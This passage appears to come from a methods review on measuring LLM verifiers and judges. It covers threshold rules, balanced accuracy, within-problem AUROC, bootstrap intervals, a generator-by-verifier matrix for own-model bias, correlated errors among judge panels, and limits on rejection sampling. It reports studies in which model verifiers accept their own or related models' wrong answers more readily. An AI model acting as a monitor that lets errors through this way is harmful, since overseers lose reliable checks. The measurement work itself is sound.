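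Medical statistics has a formal version of this procedure. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* (2025) gives formulas in which both the AUROC and the best cut-off of a diagnostic test depend on characteristics of the patient. If we replace the patient's characteristics with the generator, *x*, the retuned threshold is the score *c* that maximises

*F*₀(*c* | *x*) − *F*₁(*c* | *x*),

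where *F*₀ is the share of incorrect outputs that score no higher than *c*, and *F*₁ is the same share for correct outputs. This difference equals the true pass rate minus the false pass rate. The paper lists three other rules, one of which maximises the product of the true pass rate and the share of errors rejected. Different rules can choose different thresholds from the same scores, so a study has to use the same rule for every generator.

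### Getting scores from yes/no verdicts

A verifier that only accepts or rejects has no threshold to retune. Its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy, which we can show by counting pairs. We again write *t* and *f* for the true and false pass rates, and we draw one correct and one incorrect output at random.

| Correct output | Incorrect output | Probability | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Rejected | *t*(1 − *f*) | 1 |
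| Accepted | Accepted | *tf* | ½ |
| Rejected | Rejected | (1 − *t*)(1 − *f*) | ½ |
| Rejected | Accepted | (1 − *t*)*f* | 0 |

Multiplying each probability by its credit and adding the results gives (1 + *t* − *f*)/2, the balanced accuracy. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) gives a general formula for tied scores, and this is its two-group case. An "AUROC" computed from yes/no verdicts therefore adds no information to the two rates, and comparing it with an AUROC from graded scores is misleading. For the earlier generator in the last example, the graded scores give 0.938, but the accept/reject decisions based on them give only 0.90.

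There are two common ways to get a graded score from a model judge. Before the judge writes "yes" or "no", it assigns a probability to each word, and the score can be

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

Using the judge's probabilities as scores takes a single run, but some commercial models don't provide them. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, the reasoning may already have settled the verdict, and most scores will then be close to 0 or 1.

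The other way is to run the judge several times with random sampling and use the share of positive verdicts as the score. Five runs give only six possible scores, so many outputs will tie. How much this helps depends on whether the verdicts on the same output vary between runs. Suppose the judge accepts each correct output with probability 0.9 and each wrong one with probability 0.6, independently on every run. One verdict per output gives an AUROC of 0.65, five give about 0.86, and with enough runs the AUROC approaches 1. If the judge instead always accepts the same 90% of correct outputs and the same 60% of wrong ones, the AUROC stays at 0.65 however many times it runs. Coherent errors may well be closer to the second case, since a judge that finds an argument convincing once is likely to find it convincing again.

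A study has to use the same method and the same number of runs for every generator. Otherwise, a change in method can shift the AUROC by as much as a change in generator.

### What balanced accuracy measures and conceals

Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy because it determines how well a judge can detect differences between models. If a generator's real accuracy is *a*, a judge will accept a share *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*) of its outputs. For two generators whose real accuracies differ by Δ*a*, the measured difference is

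(*t* − *f*) × Δ*a*.

With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.4, a real improvement from 60% to 70% appears as one from 70% to 75%. The factor *t* − *f* is Youden's J, so the judge with the highest balanced accuracy preserves the largest share of any real difference.

When one class is rare, the worse judge can have the higher ordinary accuracy. In an example from Collot and colleagues, 8.3% of 1,000 responses broke a safety rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the other responses, while a second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has higher ordinary accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) because it makes fewer mistakes on the many harmless responses, but the first has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75).

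They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, each of which had to rank five models. Choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy gave the best ranking in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for ordinary accuracy and 61.7% for F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The simulated judges' true and false pass rates were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Real judges rarely vary that much, so the percentages could be different for them.

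The argument assumes that *t* and *f* are the same for every model under comparison. Collot and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations, where they mention judges that favour their own outputs or those of related models. The assumption also fails if the false pass rate rises with generator strength. Suppose two generators are both 60% accurate, and a judge accepts 90% of the correct outputs from each, but 30% of the first generator's errors and 60% of the second's. The judge will accept 66% of the first generator's outputs and 78% of the second's, so the second will appear 12 points better even though they are equally accurate.

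Balanced accuracy also gives equal weight to the false pass rate and the false rejection rate. The two verifiers below have the same balanced accuracy but would have very different effects on 1,000 outputs from a generator that is 60% accurate.

| | Verifier C | Verifier D |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 98% | 60% |
| False pass rate | 50% | 12% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Correct outputs accepted | 588 | 360 |
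| Wrong outputs accepted | 200 | 48 |
| Precision | 75% | 88% |

Verifier C accepts more than four times as many errors as verifier D, which rejects 40% of the correct work. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how easily the generator can try again.

Balanced accuracy can hide a rise in false acceptance, which is a serious weakness when measuring whether a verifier keeps pace with stronger generators. If the true pass rate rises from 90% to 98% and the false pass rate from 30% to 38%, balanced accuracy stays at 0.80. A study should therefore always report both rates alongside balanced accuracy.

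### Comparing answers to the same problem

A scoring model that ignores the solutions can still reach a high AUROC, as the earlier example of an easy and a hard problem showed. Counting the pairs of right and wrong outputs shows why. With 100 attempts at each problem, the easy one has 90 right and 10 wrong outputs, all scored 0.8, and the hard one has 10 right and 90 wrong, all scored 0.3.

| Correct output from | Wrong output from | Pairs | Credit |
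|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 900 | 450 |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 900 | 450 |
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 100 | 0 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 9,000 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.90, and the AUROC within each problem is 0.50. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the relationship as

pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC,

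where λ is the share of pairs in which both outputs answer the same problem. In this example λ is 0.18, and the between-problem AUROC is 8,100/8,200, or 0.99.

On a full benchmark, λ is tiny. If 1,000 problems contribute equally, only one pair in 1,000 has both attempts from the same problem, so the pooled AUROC almost entirely measures how well the scores rank problems. With a single attempt per problem, λ is zero.

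*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) examines programs that predict whether an AI agent's run will fail. In its data, more than 99.93% of the pairs of failed and successful runs came from different tasks or different models. A score based only on how often each model failed each task reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.945. Within tasks, its AUROC was necessarily 0.500, because all of a model's runs on a task received the same score.

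Bulut applied the same check to a probe that reads a model's hidden states and predicts whether its solution will be correct. After the first four tokens of a solution, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 on 128 maths problems. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts to compare, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496. The probe had evidently learned which problems were hard. Four tokens contain very little of a solution, so this is weak evidence about verifiers that read the whole text. In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' study, within-task predictions improved later in the run.

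Pooling across problems can also inflate balanced accuracy for yes/no verdicts. With a threshold of 0.5, the verifier in the two-problem example accepts everything on the easy problem and nothing on the hard one. Its pooled true pass rate is 90%, its false pass rate is 10% and its balanced accuracy is 0.90. On each problem alone, the two rates are equal and the balanced accuracy is 0.50. Pooled verifier gain is 0.90 − 0.50, or 0.40, but Zhou and colleagues' method of averaging over problems gives zero.

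A verifier used for filtering or rejection sampling chooses among answers to one problem, so it needs a high within-problem AUROC. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) makes this argument about a method that weights each answer's vote by the model's confidence. A confidence score that is the same for every answer to a question can't affect the vote, however well it separates easy questions from hard ones. If the system only has to decide which questions to pass on to a person, pooled AUROC is more relevant because recognising hard questions is useful for that task.

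The usual way to get a single within-problem figure is to compute the AUROC for each problem and average the results with equal weight. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) does this and leaves out problems whose answers are all correct or all wrong, because they have no pairs of right and wrong answers to compare. As with matched problems, which problems remain depends on the generator and the number of attempts, so a comparison between generators should use only problems on which every generator has both right and wrong answers.

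Equal weighting gives a problem with one error as much influence as a problem with 30. Bulut instead weighted problems by number of failures, which gave the 0.496, and by number of pairs, which gave 0.515. Neither differs significantly from chance. The choice of weighting could matter more with few problems, so the study's plan should specify it.

The calculation compares each coherent error only with correct answers to the same problem. This removes the effect of difficulty when comparing coherent errors with surface errors. Otherwise, the two may differ partly because coherent errors come from harder problems.

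Pooling different benchmarks or generators causes similar problems. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) tests its methods on four parts of a benchmark and averages the four AUROCs, because a pooled AUROC can reverse the ranking of two methods. If a study pools a weak and a strong generator, a verifier can score higher just by recognising the strong generator's style.

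### Margins of error

Strong generators supply few errors, so their false pass rates are uncertain. If a verifier accepts 20 of 50 errors, the measured rate is 40%. A common choice for the 95% interval is the Wilson interval, which for a measured rate *p* and *n* errors runs between

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

If a verifier accepts 20 of 50 errors, the 95% Wilson interval for its false pass rate is about 28% to 54%. If it accepts 200 of 500, the interval narrows to 36% to 44%. The Wilson formula also works when a verifier accepts none or all of the errors, where simpler formulas fail. A verifier that accepts none of 50 errors could still have a false pass rate of up to 7%.

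The comparison between two generators is even less certain. With 50 errors from each generator and false pass rates around 40%, the margin of error on the difference is about ±19 percentage points. Splitting the errors into coherent and surface errors makes each sample smaller, so researchers need to base the planned sample size on the coherent errors.

These calculations treat every error as an independent test of the verifier, and repeated attempts at one problem are not independent. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured the dependence in 24,998 groups of eight answers, each group written by Qwen2.5-1.5B for one maths problem. The correlation between the verifier's mistakes within a group was 0.530. The effective number of independent observations in a group of *k* is

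*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation. For eight answers this is 8/4.71, so they carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

Suppose a study has 400 errors, eight from each of 50 problems, and the verifier accepts 40% of them. If we treat the errors as independent, the interval for the false pass rate is 35% to 45%. With Xin's correlation, the effective sample size is only about 85 errors, and the interval is 30% to 51%.

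The value of 0.530 won't apply directly to a model judge. The verifiers were rule-based programs that compare an answer with the key, and they disagreed about some answer formats much more than others. The correlation was close to zero for answers with a unit attached and 0.69 for those with square roots. Xin also notes that the 0.530 partly reflects differences in difficulty between problems. A study should estimate the correlation from its own verdicts, using only the wrong outputs if it is measuring the false pass rate.

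It is often simpler to skip the correlation and use a bootstrap that resamples whole problems, as both Bulut and Xin do:

1. From the study's *N* problems, draw *N* at random with replacement. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep every output and verdict that belongs to each drawn problem, for all generators. A problem drawn twice counts twice.
3. Recalculate all the figures, including the differences between generators. If the study retunes the threshold, repeat the tuning too.
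4. Do this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Each draw uses the same problems for every generator, so the effect of a problem that raises two generators' false pass rates largely cancels out of the difference between them. The interval for the difference can therefore be much narrower than the two separate intervals would imply.

The number of problems limits the precision, however many attempts each one gets. Bulut's pooled AUROC of 0.849 came from 1,024 solutions to only 128 problems, and its 95% interval runs from 0.735 to 0.919. With only 10 or 15 problems, the bootstrap becomes unreliable and tends to give intervals that are too narrow. It also can't account for wrong labels, since every resample draws on the same labels.

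## Testing a verifier from the generator's own model family

Many systems use the same model, or two models from the same developer, as generator and verifier. This complicates the measurement because a verifier may accept its own errors, or those of related models, more readily than errors from other models. For example, Qwen2.5-72B had a false pass rate of 83% on errors by Qwen3-32B, but we can't tell from that figure alone how much is due to the generator's strength and how much to the models being related.

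### The generator-by-verifier matrix

To separate the two, several models answer the same problems, and each model then judges all the answers known to be wrong, including its own. The verifier sees each answer in a fresh conversation that doesn't identify the model that wrote it. The false pass rates form a square table, with each model's rate on its own errors on the diagonal. Here is an invented example with two models.

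| | A's errors | B's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier A accepts | 60% | 45% |
| Verifier B accepts | 40% | 50% |

Verifier A accepts 15 percentage points more of its own errors than of B's, but A's errors may be more convincing to everyone. It also accepts 20 points more of A's errors than verifier B does, but A may just be a lenient verifier. To remove both influences, we can treat each rate as a sum:

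false pass rate = baseline + verifier's leniency + persuasiveness of the generator's errors + own-model effect,

where the last term applies only on the diagonal. Let *d* be the amount by which A's errors are more persuasive than B's. The first row then gives 15 = own-model effect + *d*, and the second gives 10 = own-model effect − *d*. Adding them gives an own-model effect of 12.5 points, and *d* is 2.5. The columns give the same effect and show that A is 7.5 points more lenient than B. A shortcut is to subtract the average off the diagonal from the average on it, which is 55 − 42.5.

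A verifier can accept its own errors more often than another model's without any own-model effect. Suppose A accepts 70% of its own errors and 60% of B's, while B accepts 50% of A's and 40% of its own. The own-model effect is zero because both verifiers accept A's errors 10 percentage points more often than B's. A is also more lenient, accepting each model's errors 20 points more often than B does.

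With only two models, we have to assume the effect is the same size for both. With three or more, the off-diagonal rates are enough to estimate leniency and persuasiveness, so we can estimate a separate effect for each verifier. With a larger matrix, we can also add a separate term for different models from the same family. Two models from each of two developers make 16 pairings: four pair a model with itself, four pair different models from the same family, and eight pair models from different developers.

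The extra pairings need more verdicts but no more labels. Six generators with 400 errors each require 2,400 labelled errors, and six verifiers judging all of them produce 14,400 verdicts. In the two-model example, 400 errors per generator would give the 12.5-point estimate a margin of error of about ±5 points, if we treat the four rates as independent. With 50 errors per generator, the margin would be about ±14 points, and the data would be compatible with no effect.

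A second matrix for correct outputs is useful. If verifier A also accepts its own correct outputs more often, by the same 12.5 points, it is lenient towards its own work but no worse at telling right from wrong, as measured by Youden's J.

Percentage points work poorly near the extremes, since a verifier that accepts 95% of other models' errors can't accept 12.5 points more of its own. Researchers therefore often use odds, the acceptance rate divided by the rejection rate. In the example, the odds are 1.5 and 0.818 in the first row and 0.667 and 1 in the second. The own-model effect multiplies the odds of acceptance by √(1.5 × 1 / (0.818 × 0.667)), or 1.66.

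### A six-by-six matrix for medical images

*Verification Mirage* applied this design to six open models that answer questions about medical images, using five sets of questions. After adjustment for how lenient each verifier was and how persuasive each generator's errors were, the odds that a model accepted an error were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the error was its own. The increase was statistically significant for all six models. If a verifier would accept another model's error on some question half the time, it would accept its own about 70% of the time at the lowest of these odds ratios and about 90% at the highest.

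When checking only their own answers, the same models accepted an average of 71.0% of the wrong ones across the 30 combinations of model and question set. In 27 of the 30, they accepted wrong answers more often than they rejected right ones. The 71.0% alone is weak evidence of an own-model effect, because a verifier might be just as lenient with other models' answers. Medical images also seem unusually difficult. Five models had false pass rates 22 to 34 points higher on samples of medical questions than on general ones.

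Two of the six models, Gemma-4 and MedGemma, belong to Google's Gemma line. The analysis treats them as unrelated, so if models from the same family also accept each other's errors more readily, it will underestimate the effect of self-judging for these two. The published odds ratios cover a model judging itself and do not estimate a family effect.

### Self, family and outsiders across nine benchmarks

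Lu and colleagues tested more models and subjects but made a coarser comparison. They gave 37 models nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, matrix multiplication, school maths and general knowledge. They averaged the results separately for models judging their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families.

Among the 21 post-trained models, which were trained further after learning to predict text, better solvers accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own families, but slightly fewer from models in other families. Verifier gain was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other families.

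This trend can arise without an own-model effect, though it looks like one that grows with ability. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, both verifiers accept the strong model's errors 30 percentage points more often than the weak model's, and the strong verifier accepts each model's errors 10 points less often than the weak verifier does.

| | Weak model's errors | Strong model's errors |
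|---|---|---|
| Weak verifier accepts | 30% | 60% |
| Strong verifier accepts | 20% | 50% |

The own-model effect is zero, since both diagonals average 40%. Yet the false pass rate rises from 30% for the weak model to 50% for the strong one when each judges itself, and falls from 60% to 20% when each judges the other. When a strong model checks itself, the errors come from a strong generator, but when it checks other models, they come from weaker generators on average. Stronger generators' errors are harder to reject whichever model checks them, so averaging within the three settings can't isolate the own-model effect. Lu and colleagues have verdicts for every pairing, so a matrix analysis of their data could isolate it.

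They also tested whether verifiers accept solutions that resemble their own. For 12 of the models, they used a program that converts texts with similar content into similar lists of numbers. They then averaged the similarity of each two models' solutions over all problems. The more similar the solutions, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted, both in the 24 pairings within families and in the 108 across them. A second measure, based on the probability one model assigns to the other's text, showed the same trend.

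The similarity score covers correct solutions as well as errors, so the result has another possible explanation. Two strong models will often write similar solutions because both are right, and the strong generator's few errors will be hard to reject for reasons unrelated to similarity. A more direct test would measure similarity on errors alone and compare generators of about equal accuracy.

A comparison of models before and after post-training has a related problem, because when the models judged their own answers, the generator had changed along with the verifier. Post-training raised average accuracy by 8.2% for the Qwen2.5 models and 35.4% for the Qwen3 models. Both groups then accepted more of their own errors and became more useful for checking other families. But Lu and colleagues count base and post-trained models as different families, so the "other families" result includes Qwen3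 models judging answers from their own base versions.

### Frontier models checking their own answers

In *PROVE*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger models on medical images. PROVE is a detector that asks a verifier model several questions and combines the results into a risk score. One question rephrases the original to see whether the answer changes, and another asks for a description of the visual evidence without showing the answer. The AUROC was 0.821 when GPT-5.4 verified answers by four models, and 0.726 when each model checked its own answers.

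The gap of 0.095 reflects both a switch to self-verification and a switch to weaker verifiers. For three of the four models, self-verification replaces GPT-5.4, the best verifier of the four, with a weaker one. GPT-5.4 is its own verifier in both figures. A fairer comparison keeps the verifier the same.

| Verifier | AUROC on all four models' answers | AUROC on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.821 | 0.801 |
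| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.735 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.712 | 0.642 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.689 | 0.648 |

Every verifier does worse on its own answers than on the pooled answers in the first column, by an average of 0.055 AUROC. The verifier's own answers make up a quarter of that pool, which shrinks the difference. Dividing by ¾ corrects for this and gives an own-model effect of about 0.07. This estimate is rough because the AUROC for pooled answers is not exactly the average of the four separate AUROCs.

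Zhou, Li and colleagues write that every model performs worst on its own outputs. This isn't quite true of GPT-5.4, which had an AUROC of 0.801 on its own answers and 0.799 on Gemini's. GPT-5.4 was also the best available verifier for its own answers, because the three outside models were weaker verifiers and their independence didn't make up for it.

The effect also depends on the method. A simpler detector called SelfCheck, which looks for disagreement between repeated answers, had an AUROC of 0.662 with GPT-5.4 as the common verifier and 0.650 with each model checking itself. Self-checking worked better than GPT-5.4 for two of the generators, Claude (0.661 against 0.612) and Qwen (0.750 against 0.735).

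### Invented references

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether models can spot fake entries in a bibliography. One verifier, GPT-5.1, had also written most of one group of fakes. A program made other fakes by altering details of real references, such as swapping the list of authors. In the paper, "false positives" are genuine references flagged as fake, so the table converts the paper's figures to the share of references each verifier let through.

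| Verifier | Model-written fakes | Altered references | Genuine references |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.4% | 15.4% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 27.0% | 13.4% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27.8% | 6.3% | 29.8% |

GPT-5.1 accepted a larger share of the fakes it had written than the other verifiers did, as an own-model effect would predict. However, it accepted more of everything, so part of the difference is general leniency. Subtracting each verifier's acceptance rate for altered references from its rate for model-written fakes gives a fairer comparison. The result is 19.0 points for GPT-5.1, between Qwen's 13.6 and DeepSeek's 21.5. The test included only 90 model-written fakes, and GPT-5.1 accepted about six more of them than DeepSeek did.

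These results fit neither a strong own-model effect nor the opposite idea, that a model catches its own inventions more easily because it recognises them. Kim and colleagues note that the low detection rate runs against such an advantage, but that their comparison can't separate any such advantage from the difficulty of the fakes. A matrix would need fakes from a second model, and the altered references can't replace them.

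These fakes also differ in kind from the errors in the other experiments. GPT-5.1 invented the references because a prompt told it to. They weren't failed attempts to cite real papers, so there is no reason to expect the model to accept them as real later.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced a second set of references while writing literature reviews. GPT-5.1 caught 96.4% of the wholly invented ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from a different developer, caught 96.1%. GPT-5.1 also flagged 28.5% of the genuine references, compared with Sonnet's 5.8%, so its high detection rate may be partly due to flagging more references overall. Detection differed much more clearly between the two generators, and Sonnet caught 94% of GPT-3.5's faulty references but only 58% of GPT-4's, which were more often real papers with a wrong detail.

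### Possible causes and how to separate them

The simplest cause is a shared gap in knowledge. A model that has learned something false will write it as a generator and accept it as a verifier. Its own errors all come from questions it got wrong at least once, but it may be able to answer many of the questions another model got wrong. Suppose a verifier accepts 60% of errors on questions it can't answer and 10% on questions it can. If all its own errors fall in the first group and another model's errors are split equally between the two, it accepts 60% of its own errors and 35% of the other model's, a 25-point difference that involves no bias toward its own work.

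*Verification Mirage* gives each question its own baseline, which adjusts for questions that are hard for all models but not for questions that are hard for one particular verifier. When the six models answered the questions again without seeing their original wrong answers, they gave the same or a compatible answer in 79.0% of cases. This supports the idea of a shared gap, though some matches may be coincidental, since wrong answers often match when a question has only a few options.

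A better test uses only the questions on which two generators gave the same wrong answer. If verifier A accepts that answer equally often from both, a shared gap can explain the own-model effect. If it still accepts the answer more often from its own model, something in the reasoning or the wording must contribute.

Familiar style is a second possible cause, and the one that Lu and colleagues' similarity results suggest. Researchers can test it by having a third model reword every generator's wrong solutions while keeping each step and the final answer. They then need to check that the rewording hasn't fixed the error or added a new one. If the own-model effect shrinks, style was part of the cause. GPT-5.1's verdicts on its own fake references give this explanation little support, but references are so short and standardised that they have hardly any style to recognise.

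A third explanation is that the generator has already checked its work. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek also gained almost nothing from a separate round of self-checking.

To see why this might happen, suppose model A makes 100 errors in its drafts and always catches the same 60 before it answers. The other 40 reach the verifier. If A is also the verifier and applies the same check, it accepts all 40. An outside verifier that catches 60% of errors at random would also catch about 60 of the original 100, but it would accept only 16 of the 40 on average.

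The evidence for this explanation is weak. A solution can contain the word "wait" without any real checking, and with only four families, self-checking is hard to separate from ability, since Qwen3 and DeepSeek are also the best solvers. A study could run one generator with extended reasoning on and then off, to test whether the own-model effect is larger for errors made with reasoning on. Even then, this explanation would overlap with the first explanation, because errors that survive a model's own check will often be those it can't recognize as errors.

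These explanations concern what the model wrote, but where the text appears in a conversation can matter too. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* cites Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* as evidence that a verifier shares the generator's blind spots. But the models in that test overlooked errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors appeared in the user's message, so missing knowledge can't be the reason. The matrix uses fresh conversations to exclude this effect of position. A system that asks a model to review its work within the same conversation needs a separate test that does the same.

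If the verifier accepts a wrong solution because of its style or its position in the conversation, rewording the solution or starting a new conversation may be enough. If the cause is a gap the verifier shares with the generator, the verifier needs information it didn't use the first time, which it can sometimes get without another model. In *Verification Mirage*, the verifier answered the question again, and when the two answers differed, it identified a visual detail that would decide between them. It then looked for that detail in the image without seeing either answer.

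In a first trial, this check overturned 23.9% of the false acceptances but also 12.1% of the correct ones. A more developed version, MirageCheck, had an average false pass rate 14.6 points below that of the best alternative that reasons without seeing the proposed answer. The model was the same throughout, so at least some of its failures came from how it checked answers rather than from the limits of what it could detect.

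### How much a different family helps

An outside verifier removes the own-model effect, but models from different developers still make many of the same mistakes. Tan and colleagues' second-model probe worked because models differ in the errors they repeat, and how much they differ varies with the task. In the HALLMARK test, Qwen3-235B missed about 85 of 606 fake references and DeepSeek-V3.2 missed about 54. They missed 30 of the same fakes, compared with about 8 if their misses were independent.

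*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shopping data, more directly compared judges' errors within and across model families. It calculated how strongly errors correlated among 21 judges, some of which were the same or related models with different prompts. The average correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them.

We can express this as a number of independent votes with the formula used earlier for repeated attempts, *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ). Two judges from the same family count as 2/1.53, or 1.31 votes, and two from different families count as 2/1.34, or 1.49. A second judge from a different family adds more, but still only about half a vote. All 21 judges, with an average correlation of 0.36, counted as about 2.6 votes.

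*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar result with a panel of nine judges from seven families. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). If the correlation stayed the same, adding more judges could not raise this above 1/0.391, or 2.56.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Much of the overlap came from judges wrongly choosing the label "contradiction". This error accounted for 51% of the confusions on those items, though "contradiction" was the correct label for only 16.5% of the whole set. Some of the correlation may come from items that are difficult for everyone, which raise it even if the judges have nothing else in common, and from items with wrong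 reference labels, on which every competent judge appears to fail.

These correlations are between judges, but a generator's errors and a verifier's can be correlated too. Suppose two models each get 30% of questions wrong. If their errors were independent, the second would fail on 30% of the questions the first gets wrong. With a correlation of 0.34 it would fail on 54% of them, and with 0.53 on 67%. The two models won't always give the same wrong answer, so the false pass rate may be lower than this. But a verifier that works by solving the problem itself would lack the right answer on more than half of the generator's errors, even if the two models come from different families.

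Sharing a developer is also an unreliable sign that two models judge alike. Kim and colleagues measured agreement between the verdicts of 12 models with Cohen's kappa. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed more with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (0.72) than with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.62), and DeepSeek-R1 agreed slightly more with Qwen3-235B (0.53) than with DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.50). Models that flagged references at similar rates tended to agree, whoever made them. A team choosing an outside verifier can learn more from the matrix column for its own generator's errors than from the list of developers, because the column shows which candidate accepts the fewest of those errors.

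## How much false acceptance a system can tolerate

Whether a false pass rate is tolerable depends on how often the generator is right and what the system does with outputs that pass. The effect of the generator's accuracy is easiest to see using odds, the chance that an output is correct divided by the chance that it is wrong.

### The odds that an accepted output is correct

Out of *N* outputs, *aN* are correct and the verifier accepts a share *t* of them. The other (1 − *a*)*N* are wrong and it accepts a share *f*. Dividing accepted correct outputs by accepted wrong ones gives

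odds after acceptance = *a*/(1 − *a*) × *t*/*f*.

This is the earlier precision formula in another form, since precision equals odds/(1 + odds). It separates the generator's contribution, *a*/(1 − *a*), from the verifier's, *t*/*f*. The two cases below use the false pass rates that Zhou and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-72B on a weak and a strong generator's errors. The other inputs are invented.

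| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 90% |
| True / false pass rate | 90% / 32% | 95% / 83% |
| Odds before checking | 1 | 9 |
| Verifier's factor, *t*/*f* | 2.81 | 1.14 |
| Odds after acceptance | 2.81 | 10.3 |
| Precision | 74% | 91% |
| Verifier gain | 24 points | 1 point |

Users get better answers from the stronger generator, but the verifier now contributes almost nothing. Out of 1,000 outputs from that generator, it rejects 17 of the 100 wrong ones and 45 of the 900 correct ones. A team that looks only at the share of accepted outputs that are correct would see a rise from 74% to 91% and might wrongly credit the verifier.

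Some of the drop in gain is unavoidable, because even a perfect verifier can add only 10 points to a generator that is right 90% of the time. If the false pass rate had stayed at 32%, the gain would have been about 6 points. When generators differ in accuracy, the factor *t*/*f* is therefore a better measure of the verifier's contribution than the gain is.

A better generator can even lower the quality of accepted outputs. If the verifier had accepted only 4.5% of the weaker generator's errors, its factor would have been 20 and the precision 95%. Switching to the stronger generator, with the pass rates in the table, would then lower precision to 91%.

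To find the highest false pass rate that still meets a target precision *P*, we can rearrange the formula:

*f* ≤ *t* × *a*/(1 − *a*) × (1 − *P*)/*P*.

| Target precision | Accuracy 50%, true pass rate 90% | Accuracy 90%, true pass rate 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.7% | 45% |
| 99% | 0.9% | 8.6% |
| 99.9% | 0.09% | 0.86% |

A system with a more accurate generator can tolerate a much higher false pass rate. But in both cases above, the verifier misses even the 95% target by a wide margin.

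### Resampling until an output passes

In rejection sampling, more attempts make it likelier that some answer passes, but they don't make the answer that passes any likelier to be correct. This limit on language models goes back to Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for up to *N* independent attempts at one problem. If *s* = *at* + (1 − *a*)*f* is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts, the chance of ending with a correct answer is

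precision × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

For the weaker generator in the first table, *s* is 0.61. The chance of success is 45% with one attempt, 69% with three and 73% with five, and it never exceeds 74% however many attempts are allowed. The stronger generator succeeds more often than that with a single unchecked answer.

Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in real programs. They used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, as the verifier, and much larger test sets as the reference. For most models they generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. Several weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, no matter how many programs they generated, because too many of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong. The effect came mostly from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

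Their "false positive rate" is the share of passing programs that are wrong (1 minus precision), and it is higher for weaker models. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that verifiers accept a larger share of strong generators' errors. Both patterns appear in the first table, where the share of accepted outputs that are wrong falls from 26% to 9% while the false pass rate rises from 32% to 83%.

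Iyengar measured the false pass rate itself on the two programming sets and a third, CodeContests, and found that it rose with the generator's ability. Iyengar calls this a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, though the trend they published is in the other rate and runs the opposite way. For verifiers that give scores, Iyengar attributes the rise to a badly set threshold, which retuning can correct.

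#### When another attempt does harm

A wrong answer often does more damage than no answer. If a correct answer is worth 1, no answer 0, and a wrong answer −*C*, then using an accepted answer is better on average than having no answer only when its odds of being correct exceed *C*. Those odds are 10.3 for the stronger generator and 2.81 for the weaker one, so with *C* = 4, only the stronger generator's accepted answers are worth using.

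The odds also get worse as attempts continue, because hard problems make up a growing share of those still unsolved. Suppose a generator faces 80 easy problems, which it solves in 90% of attempts, and 20 hard ones, which it never solves. The verifier accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones, and a wrong answer carries a penalty of 2.

| Attempts allowed | Correct answers delivered | Wrong answers delivered | Net value |
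|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0 | 2.8 | 66.4 |
| 2 | 78.5 | 4.7 | 69.1 |
| 5 | 79.1 | 9.1 | 61.0 |
| 10 | 79.1 | 13.9 | 51.3 |

After two attempts, nearly all the easy problems have an answer. Further attempts mostly increase the chance that the verifier accepts wrong answers to the hard problems, so two attempts is the best limit even with unlimited compute.

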